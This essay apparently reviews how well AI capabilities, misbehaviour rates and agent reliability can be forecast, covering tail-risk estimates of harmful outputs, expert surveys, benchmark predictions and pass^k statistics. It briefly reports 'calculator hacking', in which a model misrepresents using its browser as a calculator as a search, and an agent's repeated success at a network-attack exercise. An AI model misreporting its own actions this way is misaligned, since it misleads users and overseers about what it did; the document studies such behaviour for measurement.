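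Suppose that the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls by a third from the first group to the second, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then have a chance of about 1.7%, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5%. This is the same kind of curve as in PassUntil, with the number of queries in place of model size.

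Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. In their tests of harmful requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to tell whether a problem will arise once a year or every day. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

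In most of these tests, the researchers chose an exact harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, which they could do even if the model had never written the sentence. This is an exception to the idea that a forecast needs a working instance, because the evidence is a calculated probability rather than an observed event.

The exception is narrow because the researchers had to know in advance what the model would write. Hu and colleagues point out that most tasks have many correct answers, and nobody can add up the probabilities of, for example, every program that would work. When Jones and colleagues looked for any useful harmful instructions instead of one sentence, they had to generate many answers and count the successful ones, so they again needed some successes. In that more realistic setting, their predictions of whether the most dangerous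 query would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

Researchers can sometimes find rare outputs with fewer tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration to estimate the original model's rate. The method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

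### Testing forecasts on frontier models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested forecasts on GPT-5.4, which the company was about to release. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and used the rates as forecasts. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their procedure after the release.

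Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. But they were better for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5.

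Calculator hacking had first appeared in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, they found the behaviour, so they could have known about it before the public did. But they would have learned of it by seeing it happen in the simulation. Like PassUntil, the method finds a first instance sooner but still requires one. A simulation of 1 million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

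*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also includes two frontier models, but it estimates how often prompts make a model consume extreme amounts of resources. Both studies are about how often models misbehave, and neither tests whether researchers can forecast a new capability in frontier models.

The best-known forecast of that kind dates from 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from much smaller models. Snell and colleagues say GPT-4 used 1,000 times as much computing as the smaller models, compared with a factor of four in their own forecasts. But they note that the abilities OpenAI predicted had already begun to appear in the smaller models. According to Berti and colleagues, OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities.

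### Leaving the fitted curve

All these methods assume that the next model will resemble the last ones in ways that matter, and developers often break that assumption. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that *post-training*, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, can greatly change its performance even if the initial training uses no more computing. For example, a curve that related ability only to model size could not have predicted how well reasoning models such as o1 would do.

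Even loss can be a poor guide when the training data change. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues trained two copies of a LLaMA 2 model further on text in a new language, one of them with some English mixed in. The copies ended up almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, so a forecast based on loss would have treated them as the same, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, the copy trained with English improved by eight points in a short stretch of training, and the other never made a similar jump.

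*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some abilities level off as models grow and others get worse. To predict these patterns, the study used a neural network trained on the past scores of many models, and its forecasts missed by an average of 2 percentage points on 66 tasks. That accuracy is impressive, but the network has little basis for a forecast if a new training method produces a pattern that none of those models showed.

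A forecast from these curves also gives a model size or an amount of computing, not a date. A developer that has already scheduled its next training run can work out the month in which a capability will probably arrive, if it keeps the same training method and the curve holds. That is the kind of forecast the dated reading rules out. An outsider would also have to predict the developer's budget and plans.

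## How have forecasts of things no AI had done turned out?

Outsiders rarely have the data to fit scaling curves, so most public AI forecasts start from published test scores or general arguments about difficulty. Erdil (2025) describes both methods in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Forecasters using the first extrapolate from what AI systems already do and how fast they are improving. Those using the second consider how much computing the human brain needs for the task, how much training data exists, and how many resources it takes to tell a system whether it has succeeded.

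Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often more reliable once AI can do a task at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he prefers the second method, because people who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as a better version of present AI. In 2013, for example, Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Neural networks soon did tasks for which nobody had written rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. He left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

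Erdil's own forecast assumes that a machine should need no more than the brain does. He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI developers can already run that many operations, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. They still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find.

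Developers have used perhaps 10³⁰ operations so far in their search for human-level AI, and Erdil assumes that the search is equally likely to end at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the remaining 15 powers of ten and give a 20% chance of success by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but he thinks the true chance is significantly higher because developers can use extra computing to make up for a worse algorithm.

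Erdil's examples of extrapolation failing don't show that the alternative works. The most famous forecast he cites for the alternative is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, which nobody can score yet. Erdil's 10% estimate also depends on treating every power of ten as equally likely, much as Davidson's estimates depended on his reference classes. It covers AI in general, so it gives no date for any particular task.

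### Is partial success enough?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, takes a middle position. It notes that estimates based on the brain have varied greatly and favors extrapolation, but adds, "Prediction requires existing progress on a relevant benchmark" (a standard test). Once models begin to score above chance, their scores usually rise predictably as developers use more computing. Until then, it is hard to tell how much more computing they will need to start improving.

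Epoch AI makes forecasts by plotting the best score on a test over time and fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near the maximum. It expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, in 2026, and FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027. Models had not shown much improvement at proving substantial new theorems by themselves, so Epoch AI gave no date for this and said only that it could plausibly happen before 2030.

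If this is right, the dated reading is too strict, because a few correct answers are enough to predict a date. As with PassUntil, a defender of that reading could reply that each correct answer is already a working instance. That is true if the capability is solving one such problem, but not if it is solving most of them. Even while models still fail most of the time, Epoch AI's method lets a forecaster predict when they will solve most of these problems.

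### What experts expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. The writer Scott Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

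The experts' forecasts were much less accurate when Grace repeated the survey in 2022, which weakens what looks like strong evidence against the dated reading. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the new median dates. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected these to take between four and ten years.

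AI had already reached some of the milestones. An AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but experts in 2022 predicted that AI would not play well enough to win the tournament until 2027. Some may have assumed the question meant something harder. Even so, a demonstration can improve a forecast only if the forecaster knows about it and accepts that it counts.

Alexander suspects that many experts gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable. Grace asked them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. She also asked when machines would be able to do so in every occupation, which she considered the same question, and the median answer was 2138. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone moved three years further away. If "about six years" sounds right for a moderately difficult task, experts will say 2022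 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022, and one of those answers may be correct by chance.

The first survey is therefore only weak evidence against the dated reading, which only forecasts from a method stated beforehand could refute. The experts also moved their forecast for mathematics forward by 29 years. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037.

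### Forecasting test scores a year ahead

People have done better at forecasting scores on tests where AI had already made some progress. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores that AI would achieve by the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

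| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

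Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, so these forecasters judged their own uncertainty fairly well.

Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, and the survey materials may have contributed. Binksmith and colleagues gave the best existing score as 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores in hacking.

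Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, perhaps partly because of flaws in the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole test, so a model that had not seen the problems in training might have struggled to reach 88%, however good it was.

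The survey also allows a rough comparison of forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The model's reported score on FrontierMath was about 24%, when no earlier model had passed 2%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it. Epoch AI found that the earlier group's median, which o3 had passed before 2025 began, was about 30 percentage points too low, and the later group's was about 10 points too high.

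The error fell by about two-thirds, which gives some support to the comparative reading. But the two groups were different people, and models had already solved 2% of the problems when the earlier group made its forecasts. Both groups were therefore forecasting after a partial success, a larger one for the later group, so we can learn little from them about forecasts made before any success.

### Too slow or too fast?

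Other forecasters expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of forecasting) and the public. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The test's problems change, so later scores could be lower, but the experts' forecast for 2026 was clearly too low. The institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

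The best-documented forecasts that were too fast come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantifiable measures. For example, the group had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

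The group graded itself. Its 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing, which grew mostly on schedule.

The AI Futures Project then used the 65% figure to revise its dates. If progress continues at that pace, it expects the rise from automated coding to superintelligence to happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group is using progress on things AI can partly do to predict when AI will do something it has never done, which works only if the new capability depends on the existing ones in the way the group assumes.

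Forecasts like these may not be typical of what people believed. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluated a collection of published forecasts and found that most of those about 2025 overestimated progress. But it notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave forecasts because they were asked to, which may be one reason they underestimated progress instead.

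### Does a score near zero give any warning?

In July 2025 the best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5%. By 21 December it was 18.8%, according to *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money. In February 2026, traders on another Manifold question, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, thought the best score by the end of the year would most likely be between 50% and 80%. They gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. But by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

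The traders might have done better by fitting a simple S-curve to the July and December scores, which reaches about 70% by early September 2026 and almost 90% by the end of the year. The curve is rough, because 5% of the original 50 problems is only two or three problems. Epoch AI also corrected the test in June 2026 and reduced it to 43 problems, so the later score isn't strictly comparable.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best score at its release in March 2026 at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. (Astra scored 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure.)

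Nobody could have worked out this speed from the March score alone, because calculating a rate takes at least two scores. But an S-curve through the March and July scores reaches between about 60% and 68% on 3 September, depending on which day in March is used for the first score. A forecaster with both scores could therefore have predicted Astra's result quite closely.

The same method would have failed badly on the original FrontierMath test. The best score rose from 2% to about 24% within weeks. An S-curve through those two points passes 90% within about three months, but a year later the best score was 40.7%. The jump to 24% came from a new kind of model, and progress was much slower afterward. Epoch AI's reviewer had made a similar mistake, expecting a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025.

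Forecasters therefore can't tell from a score near zero whether the wait will be long or short. A second score gives them some idea of the speed of progress, but they also have to judge whether the cause of the first rise will continue. Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 are also biased examples, since they attracted attention partly for how fast their scores rose.

### Forecasts of first successes

Most of these forecasts were about improving on an existing score. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* made forecasts about ten tasks that AI had apparently not done at all. It listed two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one that it gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that it gave about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

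By 13 August, AI had done two of the easier tasks and probably a third. Anthropic's Fable model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. AI could probably also make a simple visual novel, a game where the player chooses how the story continues. Nobody had clearly shown an AI organising a child's birthday party or making a coherent four-minute film from a short prompt.

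The author thinks AI had "in spirit" completed one of the harder tasks, writing a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write such a paper. No AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, another of the harder tasks.

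AI has completed three easier tasks and arguably one harder task with more than four months of the year left, which is a good result for these forecasts. The author thinks AI reached the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but admits choosing tasks that are easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. Ten forecasts are too few to prove much, especially when their author grades them with help from AI models. Several were also close to existing successes. In 2025, for example, models had won gold at the Olympiad, failing only the sixth problem.

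Still, these forecasts gave dates and probabilities for first successes, and they were accurate enough to count against the dated reading over a single year. Forecasts over longer periods have been much less accurate. If AI has in effect produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, experts in 2016 predicted it about 40 years too late, and experts in 2022 about 11 years too late.

The result in mathematics also supports Erdil's 2025 argument that scientific reasoning should be easier for AI to learn than perception and movement, because the human brain's algorithms for reasoning are less efficient. He gave no date, but his argument was a better guide than the experts' impression that difficult mathematics must be decades away.

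### Adoption is a different forecast

The respondents in the 2025 survey also predicted the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much people use AI, but a better one than test scores, which measure only what a model can do. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained that figure, a smaller share than for any of the five tests.

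Epoch AI attributes part of the error to an old starting figure. The survey materials put revenue at $4.7 billion, a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. The AI Futures Project did better with a forecast made a few months later, which expected OpenAI alone to reach $18 billion. The company reached about $20 billion.

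All these forecasters were predicting sales of products that already worked and had many paying customers. That is far more evidence than a first success, yet most of them were wrong by almost half. A working example therefore doesn't make adoption easy to predict. It doesn't guarantee adoption either. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use in 2025, and its authors judge that the agents did struggle.

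Forecasts of adoption can also depend on capabilities that don't exist yet. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction of the estimate, language models could affect 20% of tasks, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Each automated task would cost 15% less, making it about 17.6% more productive (1/0.85), so the total gain would be about 0.8% (4.6% × 17.6%). If AI learned enough new tasks to raise the 20% to 40%, the gain would double, even if firms adopted it no faster. Erdil thinks leaving out such new tasks is the estimate's main weakness, but nobody can settle the question until the ten years are over.

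None of these surveys tests the comparative reading directly, because none asked the same people to predict routine use both before and after a first success. Researchers could do this with wedding planning by asking people now when couples will routinely leave it to an AI, and asking them again after an AI has organised its first wedding.

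## How far is one success from reliable success?

A first success shows that an agent can complete a task, but to rely on it, we need to know how often it will succeed. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each independent try. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that all k tries succeed, called pass^k, is pᵏ.

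If an agent succeeds on half its tries, its developers will almost certainly have a success to show after ten tries (pass@10 is 99.9%), but ten customers in a row will almost never all get what they asked for (pass^10 is 0.1%). To succeed ten times in a row 90% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 99% per try. To succeed a hundred times in a row that often, it needs about 99.9%.

Which of the two measures matters depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can recognise a success. A mathematician who checks proofs with Lean can discard the failures and needs only one correct proof. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time is therefore useful, because it has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 tries. But an agent that sends a refund to the wrong customer can't undo the mistake by trying again.

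Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. They usually take every possible group of k runs and calculate the share in which all k succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate for pass^8 is 2.2%. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, read this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, and call the difference between pass@8 and pass^8 the gap between "works in a demo" and "works in production".

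The gap between one success and reliable success is real, but the 2.2% estimate is misleading. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, eight users in a row will be satisfied about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The method gives the right answer on average over many experiments, but the estimate from a single experiment can be far off. Seven successes in ten would have given an estimate of zero, and nine would have given 20%.

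### Averages over many tasks

Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs on a set of tasks. The first has a 50% chance on every task, while the second always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. Over ten runs of each task, the first agent can be expected to complete 99.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and 0.1% of them all ten times (pass^10). The second scores 50% on both measures. For any given average success rate, the gap between pass@10 and pass^10 is widest when the agent has the same chance on every task.

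Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give an example between these extremes in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. An agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of the tasks it receives and an 80% chance on the other quarter, so it succeeds 35% of the time overall. If it had a 35% chance on every task, it would succeed on ten runs in a row of the same task about 0.003% of the time. With the mixture, it does so 2.7% of the time, almost always on the easier tasks.

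Real agents also do much better on some tasks than others. The agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 78% of its computer tasks at least once in ten runs and 36% every time. In three-run tests, it succeeded in about 58% of runs. If it had a 58% chance of success on every task, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once in ten runs and fewer than 1% every time.

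One success shows that an agent can solve a task, but not whether it will solve it always or only sometimes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them passed every time. On average, the repeats were worse than the recorded result where the benchmark had recorded a success, and better where it had recorded a failure. These changes largely cancelled out, so an overall score can look stable even when many of the individual results would not recur.

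Running a task more times reveals more of a model's failures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program then checked the simulated company records for wrong, missing or unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

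Many of the failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A company using such an agent might not notice the failure, and so would not know to try again.

### Why an agent fails at what it has already done

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes of inconsistency: randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan.

Language models normally pick their tokens at random, but making three smaller models choose the most likely token every time did not make any of them consistent. The computer can also behave slightly differently from run to run. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. Purely cosmetic changes to the screen lowered this share from 61% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

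Clearer instructions helped more. If a user asks for a larger heading without giving a size, an agent may reasonably choose 14 points in one run and 18 in the next, and a program that accepts only 18 will fail the first. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program would accept. In separate tests they kept the original instructions but allowed up to five retries, either telling the agent only that it had failed or having a simulated user explain what was wrong. These are the shares of tasks solved in all three runs:

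| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36% | 38% | 50% | 63% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped at least as much as up to five retries without an explanation. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from users not saying what they want. But the researchers had the grading script when they rewrote the instructions, and the simulated user also had information from the grader. An ordinary customer may not know what they forgot to specify until they see the wrong result.

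The third cause is that an agent may choose a sound plan in one run and a fragile one in the next. The researchers summarised what had worked and failed in earlier runs and gave the agent this summary as a plan. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 on the clarified tasks rose from 58% to 65% and Kimi's from 38% to 42%, but Claude's fell by about a percentage point. This method also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded, and the researchers got that information from the grader.

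A first success can help produce later ones because it gives developers a plan they know can work. They still have to find out whether the plan works when conditions change.

### Does more capability bring reliability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divided reliability into four parts:

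- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when someone rephrases the request, a tool breaks or data arrive in a different format.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.
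- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The customer-service tasks showed moderate gains and the research tasks almost none. Models handled broken tools well, but merely rewording a request still made many of them do worse. Consistency improved little, though the models' stated confidence became more accurate and the newest models broke fewer rules.

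The study's consistency score affects how we should read this result. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, because the agent has behaved the same way each time. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it three times in five therefore gets a lower score, although its users are better off.

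Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from capability, which helps a company decide where it can safely use an agent. It also means that the small reliability gains they report don't show that pass^k has barely improved. They found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest this is because large models have more ways to solve a problem. Another possible reason is that small models fail the hard tasks every time.

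Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because a capable agent is certain to be reliable only if its accuracy is perfect, and agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. An agent's owner can give some tasks to a person if the agent always fails on the same identifiable ones, but if it fails on different tasks each time, the owner doesn't know which results to check.

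Results from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran newer models eight times on auditing tasks, support this reply:

| Model | Average success in one run | Success in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini completed nearly a fifth of the tasks on every attempt, while Kimi completed almost none of them that consistently. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol but no more consistent on these tasks.

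The objection is stronger for other tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models 467 tasks that involve long sequences of requests to other software. Requiring success in all five runs, instead of averaging the runs, lowered the leading models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, but it lowered the score of the small GPT-5.4 mini by 26.3 points. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass^3 (the rate of success in all three attempts) of 79%, though on only 17 tasks. The gap can therefore be small for a strong model on a well-defined task, and a forecaster who assumed that years of erratic results follow every first success would sometimes be wrong.

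Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and that an AI judged safety. They also reduced the models' randomness where they could, which may have made some agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Their choice of measures was partly subjective.

### Newer models on a harder test

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. In these tasks an agent has to check whether each step of an analysis is justified before taking the next. For example, if inspectors can't agree on which circuit boards are faulty, the agent should stop before using their judgements to calculate whether production is under control.

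Each model attempted every task three times. Individual models solved 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and 10% to 29% all three times (pass^3). GLM-5.3-Flash tied for the highest pass@3, at 37%, but its pass^3 was only 20%. GPT-6 Astra had a lower pass@3, at 33%, but its pass^3 was 29%, so it solved nearly all of those tasks every time. A demonstration chosen from several tries would favour GLM, although Astra is more dependable.

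Some failures were very consistent. On 18 tasks, the correct response to a failed check was to switch to a different analysis, and 11 of the 13 models never solved the same one of these tasks in all three attempts. Most of those 11 didn't solve any of them even once. The agents often calculated correctly that a check had failed, then carried on anyway.

An instruction that makes an agent more reliable in one situation can make it less reliable in another. Telling the models that they could stop early raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should have stopped or changed course, but lowered it from 82% to 67% on decisions where it should have continued.

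The scoring was strict enough that an agent failed if it ran a forbidden calculation, even if its report told the reader not to rely on the result. When experts reviewed a sample of decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course, they judged the reports acceptable about half the time, whereas the scoring program had passed only 17%. The figures for complete success may therefore understate how often an agent's report would be good enough to use.

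### How long a task can an agent complete reliably?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizons by recording how often it succeeds at tasks that take people different amounts of time. METR then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

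In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of almost 11. The 50% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR raised that estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026, and in March it corrected its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%.

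Extending the November curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That estimate is unreliable, because a few faulty tasks could account for most of the failures at that end of the curve. But it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what work someone could leave entirely to the model.

A horizon is also an average over tasks. A 50% chance at five-hour tasks could mean that the model solves every such task half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. A user could learn to avoid the impossible tasks in the second case, but would have to check every result in the first.

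METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could therefore report only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon would be easier to measure because it is shorter.

### From a first success to a frequent one

Successes in AISI's 32-step network exercise appeared to become frequent quickly. In May 2026 AISI reported 6 successes in 10 runs, up from Claude Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 in April.

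The observed success rate doubled in a month, but ten runs per result are too few to establish that the true rate did. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If the true rate had been 45% both times, two sets of ten runs would have differed by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The later result is good evidence that the first success was not a fluke, but weaker evidence of how fast the rate was rising.

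Whether 30% is a low success rate depends on who is using the system. A company that uses an agent to test its own network would be frustrated if the agent failed seven times in ten. But an attacker who needs only one success and can try ten times would have a 97% chance of getting it, if the tries are independent and the failures don't alert anyone. For this kind of misuse, a first success may be much closer to a practical threat than to a dependable product.

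### What it costs to prove reliability

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at Zero Energy, which supports only the conclusion that its true success rate is at least 78%, at the 95% confidence level. An agent with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Peng and colleagues give a similar figure for their experts' review, where 20 correct decisions out of 20 support a lower limit of 86%.

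The rule of three, which puts an upper bound on the success rate after a run of failures, also puts one on the failure rate after a run of successes. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. The exact number is 2,995, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

| Success rate to be shown | Trials needed, with no failures |
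|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has said that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work to achieve. But proving each one takes about ten times as many trials as the one before. A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed to prove 99.9% reliability from 2,995 to about 4,740.

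An agent also has to be much better than 99.9% reliable to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 1,000 tries would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance, it could fail only about once in 28,000 tries.

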